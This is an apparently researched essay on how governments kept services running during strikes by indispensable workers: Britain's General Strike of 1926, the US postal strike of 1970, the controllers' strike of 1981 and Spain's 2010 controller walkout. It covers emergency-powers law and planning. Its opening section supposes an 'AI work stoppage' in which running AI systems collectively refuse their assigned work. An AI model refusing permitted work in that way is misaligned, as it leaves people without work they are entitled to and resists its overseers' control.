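# Strikes by indispensable workers and how governments replaced them: 1926, 1970, 1981 and an AI work stoppage

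## The three strikes and why the strikers seemed impossible to replace

Indispensable workers are people whose absence quickly stops a service that many other activities depend on. Railway workers, power station crews, mail sorters and air traffic controllers have all fitted that description, and a government can rarely stand aside for long when they strike. Britain's government faced such a stoppage in the General Strike of 1926, and the United States government faced two, the postal strike of 1970 and the air traffic controllers' strike of 1981. Each time, the government kept part of the service going with substitute labour, which here means anyone who does the strikers' work during the stoppage, whether volunteers, troops, supervisors, colleagues who stayed on the job or new recruits.

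The strikers lost in 1926 and 1981, but the result in 1970 was mixed. The postal workers went back to work within three days of President Nixon's order sending troops into New York, but they won pay rises and the right to bargain over their pay.

A similar problem could now arise with software. In an AI work stoppage, many running AI systems would openly refuse their assigned work, unlike in an outage or when an owner decides to pause the systems. Whether the methods of 1926, 1970 and 1981 would help depends a good deal on why the human strikers were hard to replace, and the reason was different in each strike.

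### Britain, May 1926

The 1926 strike began in the coal industry, where the mines had gone back to private owners in 1921 and the owners wanted to cut wages. A Royal Commission recommended wage cuts in March 1926. The owners then demanded large cuts, an eight-hour day and a return to separate pay settlements for each district, and they locked out more than a million miners who would not accept. The National Archives' *The General Strike* reports that a trade union conference voted to strike in support of the miners while the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, went on negotiating with the government. It adds that on 2 May the Cabinet learned that printers at the *Daily Mail* had refused to print a leading article against the strike, and broke off the talks.

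The 1926 strike started at one minute to midnight on 3 May and lasted nine days. The strikers wanted to protect the miners' terms and asked nothing for themselves. *The General Strike at 100* (O'Halloran and Graves, 2026) records that the TUC called the strike off on 12 May with no guarantees or concessions. *The 1926 General Strike and Parliamentary Democracy* (History of Parliament, 2026) describes the TUC as largely unprepared and its decision as a surrender. The miners stayed out for about six more months, then went back in November for lower wages and longer hours.

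Counts of the strikers vary because people counted different things. The National Archives gives over 1.5 million who stopped work in solidarity with the miners, and O'Halloran and Graves give more than 1.7 million. History Revealed's *What is strike action?* reaches about 2.55 million by starting from the year's total for all strikes and assuming that it includes the locked-out miners. That roughly fits the lower figures, since 1.5 million strikers plus a million miners makes 2.5 million. But the ONS, Britain's statistics office, lists coal miners among its own "over 1.5 million". University of Warwick's *General Strike Day 1* gives the highest number, 3.5 million "thought to be on strike", which looks like a first-day impression that later counts did not support.

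### The United States mail, March 1970

Congress set postal pay, and postal workers had no right to bargain over it. A New York letter carrier took 21 years to reach the top of his grade, and he then earned $1,500 a year less than a city garbage collector with three years on the job, according to *After Action Report, Operation Graphic Hand* (1970), by the US Army, which later had to help move the mail. The carriers wanted a scale from $8,500 to $11,700 that they could climb in five years. According to *The Postal Record* (2018), the letter carriers' magazine, one carrier in four quit each year, and some who stayed were poor enough to qualify for welfare.

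After a congressional committee approved a smaller pay rise than the carriers wanted, the Manhattan and Bronx branch of their union voted on 17 March to strike, by roughly 1,555 votes to 1,055, and pickets went up the next day. This was a wildcat strike, meaning the national union had not authorized it, and it was illegal because federal law forbade government employees to strike. A judge issued injunctions (court orders enforceable by fines or jail) on the first day, but they had no immediate effect. On 20 March the heads of seven postal unions agreed to urge their members back to work in return for talks, but the strikers ignored them. By the 21st the walkout had reached Boston, Chicago, Detroit, Denver and Los Angeles.

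Nixon declared a national emergency on the afternoon of 23 March and sent servicemen into New York post offices that night. Most strikers across the country had returned to work by the 25th, and on the 26th the Post Office recorded normal operations at every office except Chicago, which had ten inches of snow.

The Army's report gives three different figures for the size of the strike and does not reconcile them. Its summary estimates that 200,000 of 750,000 postal workers were off the job at the peak. An annex lists 151,745 employees at 668 offices as on strike or having failed to report. The report also includes a Post Office estimate of 160,000 for 22 March. Zinn Education Project's *Postal Workers Strike* gives a higher figure, 210,000. Between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the workforce was therefore off the job, and the most exact figure, 151,745, is not obviously the most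 accurate.

### American air traffic control, August 1981

The Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) opened talks in February 1981 with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employed its members. *More Than a Labor Dispute*, by Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz, lists the main items among PATCO's ninety-seven demands as a $10,000 raise for every controller, a 32-hour week instead of 40, and full retirement benefits after twenty years. The FAA estimated that the demands would cost more than $700 million in the first year. The two sides reached a tentative deal worth about $40 million, but PATCO's members rejected it by 95 percent.

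The air traffic controllers walked out on 3 August 1981. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, and a minority did. The government dismissed the rest, about 11,400 people, and later had the union decertified, which removed its legal right to represent controllers.

Sources also differ on the number of strikers in 1981. The FAA's own history gives nearly 12,300 out of 15,000 union members. The NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System*, a special investigation by the federal transport safety board, gives about 11,400 out of 17,272 controllers. Most of the difference of 900 would be explained if the safety board left out the strikers who returned before the deadline, whom the FAA puts at about 875. Butterworth and colleagues report nearly 13,000 out of "17,500 members", but 17,500 is close to the safety board's figure for all controllers, so they probably confused the workforce with the union.

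The same confusion may explain a disagreement on the first evening. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Traffic Controllers Strike*, a television broadcast of 3 August, the union claimed that 85 percent were out and the FAA said closer to 70. Divide 12,300 by the union's membership and the answer is 82 percent; divide it by all controllers and it is 71. Both sides could have been roughly honest. (The broadcast also called this the first strike ever by federal employees, eleven years after the postal strike.)

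The table sets the three strikes side by side, with ranges where the sources differ.

| | General Strike, Britain | Postal strike, United States | Controllers' strike, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3–12 May 1926 | 18–26 March 1970 | From 3 August 1981; dismissals after 48 hours |
| Strikers | 1.5 to 1.7 million, besides over a million locked-out miners | About 152,000 to 210,000 | About 11,400 to 13,000 |
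| Share of the workforce | Equal to roughly 30% of all trade unionists | 20–28% nationally; about 85% in the New York postal region | 66–75% of all controllers |
| Main substitutes | Civilian volunteers, sailors, soldiers | Regular troops, National Guard and reservists | Supervisors, non-striking controllers, military controllers |
| Days until service recovered | Nine days of strike, then a gradual return | 8 | Roughly 1,000, until the last flight restrictions ended |
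| Result for the strikers | Defeat | Mixed: sent back without a settlement, then won pay rises and bargaining rights | Defeat: dismissed, union decertified |

Two of these entries are less certain than they look. The British share is the number of strikers divided by the 5.5 million union members given in Hachette Learning's *The General Strike of 1926*, although many non-unionists also came out. It also doesn't reflect how much more complete the stoppage was in the trades the TUC called out. The figure of 1,000 days for 1981 rests on a 2012 blog post, *The Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) Strike*, which puts the end of the last special restrictions in the spring of 1984. A blog post is a weak source for a date, but staffing records make a slow recovery easy to believe. An audit by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, counted 13,200 fully qualified controllers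 just before the strike, about 3,400 after it, and only about 8,300 in September 1985.

### What made each group look indispensable

The strikers of 1926 were powerful because there were so many of them and because they ran transport and power, without which an industrial economy can make or sell very little. The TUC called out "first-line" workers in transport, printing, iron and steel, building, electricity and gas. It told people who distributed food, ran health and sanitary services or built homes and hospitals to stay at work. According to the University of Warwick's account, public transport nearly stopped on the first day, thousands of Londoners walked to work, and no national newspaper appeared.

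According to Oxford Alumni's *100 Years Since the General Strike*, which discusses a book by the historian Jonathan Schneer, ordinary miners saw a strike backed by the whole labour movement as their "ultimate weapon". But their leaders hoped the threat alone would move the owners, and worried that an actual general strike would bring in the government, with unpredictable results.

The strikers of 1926 seemed impossible to replace because the government would have had to find outsiders for a million and a half jobs in the same week. Few people could have doubted that an outsider could unload a ship or drive a lorry.

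The postal workers of 1970 were less specialized than the railwaymen of 1926. Army planners decided that a substitute letter carrier needed only to be able to read, write and understand numbers. The strikers seemed hard to replace partly because the planners estimated that full carrier service in New York City alone would take 50,000 people. But the main reason was that the strike began in New York, where the post office handled 35 million of the country's 270 million daily pieces of mail, including the paperwork American finance then depended on.

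Time's *The Strike That Stunned the Country* reported that after only a few days, banks and insurers could neither send bills nor receive payments. Consolidated Edison, the city's power company, normally took in and paid out $3 million a day and was now moving no money. Share certificates and cheques were not reaching Wall Street, and officials of the New York Stock Exchange were considering a shutdown. The Army's planners had already ranked mail for Manhattan's financial district above service to the greater New York area and below only military mail overseas.

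The strike also idled offices whose staff were willing to work. Nearly all mail for New York State entered through sorting centres in New York City and Buffalo, and postal workers in both cities struck. The Post Office responded with embargoes, refusing to accept mail for areas that could not handle it. On 21 March the department counted 2,672 offices out of action through strike or embargo, four times the 668 that the Army's report lists as struck at the peak. In *Remarks About Work Stoppages in the Postal System*, Nixon (1970) said that veterans and the elderly were waiting for government cheques, the poor for medical services and assistance, and soldiers in Vietnam for letters from home.

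The controllers are the clearest case of strikers who seemed indispensable because of their skill. In 1981 commercial aviation carried some 800,000 passengers a day on 14,000 flights, along with blood supplies, spare parts and paper for bank transfers. None of it could move safely without people trained to keep aircraft apart. The FAA's school in Oklahoma City ran a course of 17 to 21 weeks, and a recruit then needed years of practice in a working facility. John Carr, who led a later controllers' union, said the whole training took three to five years. There was no pool of spare civilian controllers.

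Butterworth and colleagues report that controllers were certain the airlines could not do business without them, and PATCO's president, Robert Poli, had promised that "the skies will be silent". Many strikers also assumed the government would give way, and one later said he had thought Reagan was bluffing.

The strike grounded about 35 percent of commercial flights on its first day. The safety board investigated in August and September and found that the system could handle 75 to 83 percent of the airlines' pre-strike schedule. Four years later, the number of qualified controllers was still more than a third below full strength, according to GAO's staffing figures, which contradicts Butterworth and colleagues' conclusion that the controllers were easy to replace. The strikers were right about how long it takes to train a controller, but they wrongly assumed that the airlines needed all of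 them at once.

### Delivered share and tolerated minimum

A strike by skilled and badly missed workers can therefore still fail, and two quantities devised for this reference help to show how. The *delivered share* is the part of normal output that non-strikers and substitutes produce. The *tolerated minimum* is the smallest part of normal output that the public and the government will temporarily accept. A strike puts pressure on the government while the delivered share is below the tolerated minimum. The government can therefore raise the delivered share, lower the tolerated minimum, or get the strikers back.

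A hypothetical parcel service has 1,000 workers who deliver 100,000 parcels a day. When 700 of them strike, the remaining 300 deliver 30,000 parcels, a delivered share of 30 percent. If the public will accept half the usual service for now, the tolerated minimum is 50 percent, and the strike leaves deliveries 20,000 parcels a day below it.

Four hundred soldiers working at half a regular worker's pace would add exactly 20,000 parcels and close the gap, as would the return of 200 strikers. Alternatively, the government could ask everyone to send only urgent parcels. If people comply and accept the result, the tolerated minimum might fall to 30 percent, and the strike would stop putting pressure on the government even though deliveries hadn't increased. The government could also combine smaller versions of these measures. Two hundred soldiers at half pace would raise the delivered share to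 40 percent, and a milder appeal to the public would lower the tolerated minimum to 40 percent.

The minimum service that people will tolerate tends to rise as a strike goes on. At 30 percent service the backlog grows by 70,000 parcels a day, and after ten days it equals a full week's work for the entire staff. A household that can ignore a late parcel in the first week may have run out of something by the third. Strikers, meanwhile, are living on savings or strike pay. In 1926 the British unions were struggling to support their members within nine days. A stalemate near that minimum favors the side that can wait longer.

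Averages can also hide how severe a strike is in particular places. In March 1970, roughly three-quarters of American postal workers were on the job, but deliveries in New York City had stopped altogether. One has to calculate the effect separately for each place and each kind of service, because spare sorters in Atlanta could not help a bank in Manhattan.

The weak point of the device is the tolerated minimum, which nobody measured in any of the three strikes. If we infer from the controllers' defeat that the public tolerated a reduced schedule, we can't then use that tolerance to explain the defeat. Evidence from before the outcome is better. For example, the Stock Exchange talked of closing after a few days without mail, which puts the tolerated minimum for Wall Street's mail well above what the city was getting.

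## Emergency powers: what the law allowed and what it did not

Declaring an emergency gives a government legal powers that it does not have under ordinary law. The British government in 1926 and the American government in 1970 used these powers to bring in other people to do the strikers' work, but neither could use them to order strikers back to their jobs. In 1981 Reagan declared no emergency because an ordinary statute already let him dismiss the controllers.

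### Britain under the Act of 1920

In 1926 British ministers relied on the *Emergency Powers Act 1920*, which dated from an earlier coal strike. The Act let the King, in practice on his ministers' advice, proclaim a state of emergency when a group had taken or was threatening action likely to deprive a substantial part of the population of "the essentials of life" by interfering with transport or with the supply of food, water, fuel or light. A rail or coal strike plainly qualified, but a strike by printers or postal workers probably didn't. A British government facing a postal strike like New York's in 1970 would therefore have had to argue that the missing mail was holding up food or fuel.

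A proclamation lasted a month at most, though the King could issue another. Ministers had to tell Parliament the reason at once, and if Parliament was in a long recess, the King had to recall it within five days. New powers came only from regulations, which the King made by Order in Council, a formal decision of the monarch and ministers. The regulations could give departments whatever powers he thought necessary for keeping the peace, distributing necessities and running transport, but they lapsed seven days after ministers presented them to Parliament unless both Houses voted to keep them. Nobody could be punished without a trial, and magistrates could jail an offender for up to three months, fine him up to £100, or do both.

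A government with a majority could act within a day or two but had to go back to Parliament every month. In 1926 the King signed the emergency proclamation on 30 April, three days before the general strike began, and ministers renewed it monthly while the miners stayed out.

Two clauses limited what the regulations could contain. The regulations could not impose compulsory military service or "industrial conscription" (ordering people to do civilian work). They also could not make it an offence to take part in a strike or to persuade others peacefully to join one. Ministers could not draft a clerk to drive a train, so they had to find volunteers.

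The 1926 regulations closely followed those that ministers had issued in 1921, during another coal dispute. The 1921 regulations, as printed in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, made it an offence to impede any measure for securing or distributing food, fuel and other necessities. Nobody committed that offence merely by striking or by peaceful persuasion. A lorry driver could lawfully stay at home, and a picket could lawfully talk him into it, but a picket who blocked a lorry driven by a volunteer could go to prison. The 1921 regulations also gave the authorities powers over meetings and processions, which could make a lawful strike harder to organize.

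Ordinary law was harsher on a few workers than the emergency regulations could be. Since 1875, gas and water workers had risked prison for deliberately breaking their contracts if they knew this would probably cut off the public's supply. Parliament extended the rule to electricity workers in 1919. The protective clauses of the 1920 Act applied only to regulations made under it, so a power station worker who went on strike in 1926 had less legal protection than a railwayman.

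Governments followed the same pattern for decades. During a dock dispute in the late 1940s, a Labour government issued regulations under the 1920 Act. According to *The Emergency Regulations in the Dock Dispute*, an article in a socialist journal, one regulation covered the use of troops and outside civilians on the docks, while striking and peaceful persuasion remained lawful. The journal opposed the regulations, so it had good reason to report any ban on striking.

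### How Nixon found his troops

American presidents had no single statute like the British Act and needed a separate legal basis for each action. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1952, after President Truman tried to take over the steel mills during a labour dispute. The final report of a US Senate special committee, *National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers* (1976), quotes Justice Black's ruling that the president's power "must stem from an Act of Congress or from the Constitution itself".

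Some of the government's actions in March 1970 did not require emergency powers. On the first day of the strike, the Post Office Department and the Justice Department suspended the postal monopoly in the areas under embargo so private firms could carry letters there. The Army's lawyers thought ordinary law also covered lending soldiers to the Post Office. They treated the loan as a service from one department to another under the Economy Act, with the Post Office paying the extra cost of about $2.5 million. The first force in New York was made up of 2,472 regular servicemen.

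The government needed further authority to use part-time soldiers, who belonged either to the National Guard, which the states normally command, or to the reserves, which are wholly federal. Section 3500 of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, let the President call up the Army National Guard if he was unable to execute federal law with the regular forces alone. In *Executive Order 11519* (1970), Nixon declared himself "unable solely with the regular forces" to do so. He signed it hours before the first soldiers started sorting mail, so he was predicting that the regular forces would not be enough.

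Section 3500 did not cover the reserves. To call them up, Nixon needed section 673, which applied only in a declared national emergency. He declared one in *Proclamation 3972* (1970), citing harm to government and business, including delays to tax receipts, welfare payments and the processing of men into the armed forces.

According to the US Army's legal annex, the proclamation would also have covered the Guard, so the executive order was not strictly necessary. The duplication probably arose because the Army's lawyers drafted the order while the Justice Department drafted the proclamation without consulting them. It caused at least one practical problem, because the law required medical examinations on arrival and before release for Guardsmen called under section 3500, but not for people ordered up under section 673.

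The emergency declaration added fewer workers than its scale suggests. The mobilized part-time force peaked at 26,007 on 25 March, and by the Army's count 13,286 of its members were reservists, whom Nixon could not have called up without the declaration. But most strikers went back to work that same day. The declaration may have mattered more as a signal that the government was prepared to keep going for weeks, though the order of events can't prove that.

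Nixon's two documents imposed no new duty on the postal workers. In his broadcast on the day he signed them, he called the troops a "supplemental work force" and promised to withdraw them as the strikers returned. The legal pressure on the strikers came from court injunctions and the existing ban on federal strikes.

### The postal emergency that outlasted the strike

Nixon set no end date in the proclamation. The Army's lawyers rejected the idea that the emergency could lapse by implication when the postal workers returned, because that would leave the legal position uncertain later. They advised the government to issue a second document ending it. They also thought the government could recall the released reservists if the strike resumed, provided that the new call-up was reasonably close to the first in time and circumstances.

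No president issued the second document. In 1972 the Senate created a special committee to study how to end the emergency that Truman had proclaimed in 1950 during the Korean War, which senators believed was the only one still in force. The committee found three others: Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, the postal emergency, and one that Nixon had declared over trade and currency in 1971. The committee staff's *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (US Senate, 1973) counts 470 provisions of federal law that the four proclamations brought into force. Some of these let a president seize property or control transport and communications.

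It is unclear how many of the 470 provisions depended on the postal emergency. In his proclamation, Nixon instructed the Secretary of Defense to carry out only section 673, but the US Senate committee's staff described his 1971 proclamation as general enough to support a large share of the emergency statutes. The committee warned in its final report that any declaration of emergency activated many laws, and no general rule required a president to name the ones he meant to use. In theory, a mail strike could have provided the legal basis for measures unrelated to the mail.

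Congress responded to the committee's findings with the *National Emergencies Act* (1976). The postal strike played a modest part in it. The committee's work grew out of alarm over the Vietnam War and the American incursion into Cambodia, but one of its more awkward discoveries was the postal emergency, which was still in force six years after the mail had returned to normal. The Act ended all powers resting on the old declarations two years after its own date, so those from the postal emergency expired on 14 September 1978, almost eight and a half years after a strike that had lasted eight days.

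For future emergencies, the Act required the President to name the statutes he meant to use and to publish the declaration. An emergency now ends on its first anniversary unless the President gives notice of renewal in the preceding 90 days, and each House of Congress must meet every six months to consider ending it. Under these rules, the postal emergency would have lapsed in March 1971 unless renewed.

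### The ordinary law behind the 1981 dismissals

The statute that Reagan relied on in August 1981, section 7311 of Title 5 of the US Code, was permanent and needed no triggering event or presidential signature to apply. It bars anyone who takes part in a strike against the federal government, or asserts a right to do so, from holding a federal job. Section 1918 of Title 18 makes violations a crime punishable by up to a year and a day in prison. Federal employees also swore on appointment that they would not strike.

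The criminal penalty helped the government act quickly. Federal employees are normally entitled to 30 days' notice of dismissal, but an agency can shorten this when it has reasonable cause to believe the employee has committed a crime punishable by imprisonment. Reagan also did not need to call up reservists, because the military controllers who filled in were already serving in the regular forces.

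The same strike ban covered the postal workers in 1970. Nixon reminded them on television that they were breaking their oath of office, but he dismissed nobody. The law gave Nixon and Reagan the same right to dismiss strikers, but it did not provide replacements, and Nixon would have needed more than ten times as many as Reagan.

### Spain in 2010: strikers under military orders

Most of the powers described so far let a government replace or punish strikers. Spain's government went further in December 2010 and compelled its air traffic controllers to work.

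On the afternoon of 3 December the controllers stopped work together, without notice, and Spain closed its airspace. That night the government transferred control of civil air traffic to the Ministry of Defence. Its decree, *Real Decreto 1611/2010, de 3 de diciembre* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2010), instructed the head of the Air Force to bring in military controllers and to require the absent civilian controllers to return to their posts.

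The next day the government declared a "state of alarm", the mildest of the three emergency regimes in Spanish law. EFE, the Spanish news agency, reported that it was the first since the constitution was adopted. *Real Decreto 1673/2010, de 4 de diciembre* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2010) gave all controllers working for AENA, the state airports company, the status of military personnel for fifteen days, subject to the Air Force's orders and to military criminal and disciplinary law. They kept their civilian licences, which mattered because the government wanted their skills. In Britain, the 1920 Act had ruled out this kind of industrial conscription.

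The decree took effect at half past twelve. An hour later 28 of the 58 control centres were working, according to EFE, which put the number of people affected by the walkout at more than 600,000. In Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 1717/2010, de 17 de diciembre* (2010), which extended the state of alarm, the government called the measure effective and stated that the controllers had returned after the declaration. But the government was justifying its own decision, and the controllers returned a little too quickly for the timing to be clear evidence that the decree worked. For nearly half the centres to be running within an hour, some controllers must already have been on their way back, perhaps because of the previous night's order or because they expected the decree. The threat of military law probably sped up the return, but by how much is unclear.

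The extension also shows that a state may want to keep compelling people to work well after a strike has ended. The government acknowledged that the controllers were working normally, but argued that the public still feared a repeat and that air traffic had not fully recovered. Congress, the lower house of Spain's parliament, approved the extension on 16 December. The controllers stayed under military authority until 15 January, six weeks after a walkout that had lasted about a day.

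The legal basis for the state of alarm was open to dispute. Under Spanish law the paralysis of an essential service justifies a state of alarm only if another listed circumstance, such as a public calamity or a shortage of basic goods, is also present. The government described the closure of the airspace as a public calamity. *Algunas consideraciones sobre la declaración del estado de alarma y su prórroga*, by the constitutional lawyers Vidal Prado and Delgado Ramos, discusses whether the decrees were unlawful. In 2016 Spain's Constitutional Court rejected the controllers' challenge and held that such a decree has the rank of a statute, so ordinary courts cannot overturn it.

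Powers to replace workers can be effective where outsiders can learn the job quickly, as in 1926 and 1970. Where they can't, a government must either accept a reduced service, as Reagan did, or compel the skilled workers to do the job, as Spain did.

If compulsion succeeds, it restores the whole workforce at once. But it depends on strikers fearing punishment more than they want to win, and on their doing careful work under threat. The Spanish case is a weak test of whether strikers will work carefully under threat, because the controllers had been out for less than a day. A workforce that had held out for months might have behaved differently under military orders.

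### The law in Britain and the United States today

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 replaced the 1920 Act in Britain. It covers more kinds of disruption, including to money, communications and health services, so a long postal strike could now qualify. Ministers can make emergency regulations only if they believe them to be urgently needed, and Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them. The regulations last for 30 days at most, though ministers can make new ones. They may not prohibit participation in a strike or any activity connected with one, which is broader protection than the 1920 Act gave. Unlike the 1920 Act, the 2004 Act does not mention "industrial conscription", and the only compulsory service it expressly rules out is military, but an order forcing strikers to work would still amount to a ban on striking.

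British ministers can use soldiers as substitute labour without an emergency. The Emergency Powers Act 1964 made permanent a wartime rule that lets the armed forces do urgent work of national importance. Private employers have less freedom, because employment agencies may not supply temporary staff to cover for strikers.

The Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Act 2023 gave employers a power closer to compulsion. Employers in certain services, including rail and ambulances, could issue notices naming the workers they needed on a strike day, and a named worker who ignored the notice lost protection against dismissal. Parliament repealed the Act through the Employment Rights Act 2025.

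The United States still bans strikes by federal employees, including postal workers. The government also still has the power to call up reservists, under section 12302 of Title 10, formerly section 673. In a declared emergency, the US Code's *Ready Reserve* provision allows the government to order reservists to active duty for up to 24 consecutive months. The legal publisher Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013) gives a limit of one million at a time. A smaller call-up needs no declared emergency, but under the US Code the government cannot use it for the purposes covered by section 12406, the successor to section 3500.

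What Section 12406 allows has become less certain since President Trump tried to use it to send National Guard troops to Chicago. In December 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three not to let the deployment start while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment* (2025) reports that the majority thought "regular forces" most likely meant the regular US military. Its companion article, *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025), adds that a president probably can't call up the Guard where he has no authority to send active-duty troops.

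The ruling was provisional and concerned immigration enforcement, not a strike. Applied to the 1970 postal strike, it suggests that a president would have to identify his legal authority to use regular troops in post offices before claiming that he had too few troops. Nixon's lawyers found that authority in the Economy Act, although a court might doubt that sorting letters counts as executing the law. A president could avoid the argument by declaring an emergency and calling up the Guard with the reserves under section 12302.

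Most private-sector strikes are lawful in the United States, but under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 a president can ask a court to suspend, for up to 80 days, a strike that threatens national health or safety. The injunction stops the union from striking, but the Act also bars courts from ordering individual employees to work without their consent, so they can still resign.

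## Plans made before the strikes began

Emergency powers let a government bring in substitutes, but someone still has to find the people, vehicles and supplies. British officials had been preparing for a transport strike for about seven years when the General Strike began in May 1926. The FAA and the controllers' union both prepared fairly openly for about two years before the August 1981 strike. In March 1970, the US Army and the Post Office held their first joint planning meeting the day after the letter carriers walked out.

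### Britain's standing organization

*Winston Churchill and the General Strike* (Catterall, 2017) traces the British plan to the Cabinet's Supply and Transport Committee, which ministers created in 1919 because they feared industrial conflict. The Supply and Transport Organisation worked under the committee. George Glasgow gives the fullest account in *General Strikes and Road Transport* (1926), which has a foreword by David Lloyd George, whose government started the scheme. The ministers and officials who ran the scheme helped Glasgow, so his praise for its smoothness deserves some caution.

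The first version of the plan relied on wartime controls. The Ministry of Food still employed 11,000 officials, ran rationing and held its own stocks of flour and meat. It divided the country into sixteen areas, each with a commissioner, registered lorries and drivers, and set up emergency food depots. A one-word telegram to the commissioners would put the plan into effect. When railway workers struck in September 1919, the government requisitioned 25,000 vehicles, and Lloyd George claimed that food supplies were secure within 48 hours. The effort cost a little over £500,000.

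The organization then almost disappeared. The Ministry of Food closed in 1921, the Army's surplus lorries were gone, and their drivers had found other work. Ministers had already rejected a permanent staff as too expensive. Two officials and a clerk maintained the scheme, at a cost of £1,050 in 1922.

The scheme also survived four changes of government. Each new government appointed its own Civil Commissioners, the politicians who would take charge of the regions in an emergency, while the permanent officials stayed in place. Britain's first Labour government took office in January 1924, and when two strikes threatened that year, it relied on the scheme as wholeheartedly as its predecessors had, according to Glasgow. Stanley Baldwin's Conservative Cabinet decided to keep the scheme as soon as it took office that November.

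By 1926 the planners no longer had Army lorries or state food stocks, so they built the scheme around private hauliers. They split England and Wales into ten divisions, each with a Road Commissioner, and chose about 150 local centres, each with a committee of people from local transport firms. The committees would move vehicles from inessential to essential work. Hauliers would go on charging commercial rates, but the government would release them from existing contracts and oblige them to carry food first. If a haulier had no driver, the government would send a volunteer for the haulier to employ. Customers therefore paid for most of the emergency transport through higher prices, and the government spent about £20,000 on it in England and Wales.

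The planners had also learned from a smaller strike in 1920 by porters at Covent Garden, London's main fruit and vegetable market. That year, officials let each of the city's markets arrange its own supplies, and the better organized markets took more than their share. For 1926 they put one committee in control of all the markets. Officials had printed and sent out the priority orders well in advance, and the country had a week's food in hand when the strike began.

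### The nine months bought with a subsidy

The General Strike nearly happened in 1925. Coal owners announced wage cuts from 31 July, and the unions prepared to stop the movement of coal in support of the miners. Baldwin had just told the miners he would not subsidize the industry, but he changed his mind and paid a subsidy until 30 April 1926, at a cost of about £23 million.

Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, later said he had not had enough confidence in the Supply and Transport Organisation, and had wanted the subsidy to give a Royal Commission time to look for a fair compromise. In 1925 he instead told the House of Commons that the public was not ready for a dispute that would cost the nation far more. A minister could hardly have told Parliament he doubted the government could beat a strike, so his failure to mention those doubts then is weak evidence against his later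 account.

Preparation was probably only part of the motive for the subsidy, which cost more than fifty times the £433,000 that the government later reported as its entire direct cost of the General Strike. Spending that much makes more sense if ministers also hoped the Commission would settle the dispute.

Ministers' use of the time is harder to establish. Churchill Archives Centre's catalogue entry for the Supply and Transport Committee's minutes, *Official*, numbers the meetings from 29 April 1926 to July 1927 as 11 to 34. If the numbering began in 1924, as the reference code suggests, the committee had met only ten times before the week of the strike. Officials may have needed little from ministers, since the draft emergency regulations were complete by July 1925.

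Private citizens also prepared. In September 1925 a group led by Lord Hardinge, a former viceroy of India, founded the Organisation for the Maintenance of Supplies to enrol volunteers for a general strike. It was short of money and trained few of its recruits, and it handed its lists of volunteers to the government when the strike began. It can't have supplied enough drivers, because the government still had to open a motoring school in Hyde Park during the strike.

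### Four days in March 1970

American officials had plenty of warning that postal workers might strike. Union leaders had raised the possibility more than once. In 1968 two postal unions dropped the ban on strikes from their constitutions, and in December 1969 the letter carriers persuaded a federal court to overturn the no-strike affidavit that every federal employee had to sign. Despite these warnings, nobody made a plan for moving the mail. The US Army's after-action report shows how quickly the planners had to work once the strike began on Wednesday 18 March 1970.

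| Date and time | Step |
|---|---|
| Thursday 19 March | Military and postal officials meet for the first time, to discuss military mail |
| Friday 20 March, 09:00 | Defense Department officials discuss how troops could help the Post Office |
| Friday, 14:35 | The Army takes on planning and must estimate troops and timing for five cases, from overseas military mail to a nationwide strike |
| Saturday 21 March, 09:30 | Army, Navy and Air Force staff review a draft plan |
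| Saturday, 11:28 | The Army sends a warning order to the other services (another passage of the report puts this in the evening) |
| Sunday 22 March, 04:52 | Commanders receive orders to prepare 2,500 people for New York and 1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia |
| Monday 23 March, 09:30 | The chosen units go on one-hour alert |
| Monday, 14:15 | Nixon announces on television that he is sending troops into New York |
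| Monday, 14:45 | Units in New Jersey receive orders to move |
| Monday, 21:35 | Postal officials confirm that they want troops that night |
| Monday, 22:00, to Tuesday, 01:00 | 755 servicemen start work in three New York post offices |

Soldiers were sorting mail about 79 hours after the Army's first planning instruction. The last few hours of delay were mostly political. Commanders could make no visible move before Nixon spoke, and postal officials in New York did not want to use troops until they were certain the strikers would stay out. At 18:15 on Monday, the regional postal office was still telling the task force it would need no one before Tuesday.

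The planners took care not to provoke the strikers. At the Post Office's request, the Army kept the operation away from its civil disturbance staff, and it told troops to leave helmets, weapons and gas masks behind.

On 22 March planners also began preparing for a nationwide strike, and their list of cities grew from 25 to 35. They estimated that minimal service in those cities would take 93,600 people. They proposed calling up 115,468 part-time soldiers, because the police officers, firefighters and high school students among them would be exempt. This was more than four times the number Nixon mobilized. After four days of improvisation, the planners had a working force for only one city, and their plan for the others was untested.

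### The FAA's plan

Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA under President Carter, started the agency's strike plan. After the strike, he said he had realized as early as 1978 that only a firm response would work with PATCO. The union had already given the agency reasons to prepare. ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* describes a slowdown in 1968, when controllers followed outdated rules to the letter, and a 1970 protest in which more than 2,000 called in sick and nearly halted commercial flights. The airlines also made detailed plans.

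In August 1980, according to Aviation Week's *Aviation Daily Aviation History* (2010), the FAA was preparing for a strike in March 1981, when PATCO's contract would expire. In the worst case, it would cancel all but long-haul flights. Keeping those flights makes sense because passengers can drive 200 miles but have no good substitute for a flight across the continent. By November, the agency expected to handle 35 to 40 percent of scheduled traffic in the worst case, Aviation Week reported.

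Like Britain's, the plan then passed from one administration to the next. Bond left office on the day of Reagan's inauguration, and Dollars & Sense's *The Economics of the Air Controllers’ Strike* reports that Reagan's team adopted the Carter plan but changed the scheduling of commercial flights and replaced warnings of dismissal with immediate dismissal. When the strike came, Reagan still gave the strikers 48 hours to return to work.

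Dollars & Sense argued that the FAA had wanted a confrontation. The agency paid consultants $3 million to study poor morale among controllers, and when their 1978 report blamed harsh, outdated management, the FAA kept its methods and started preparing for a strike. Bond's own dates fit that sequence. But the FAA would have made much the same preparations if it had only expected a strike, and PATCO had disrupted flights twice before the agency hired the consultants.

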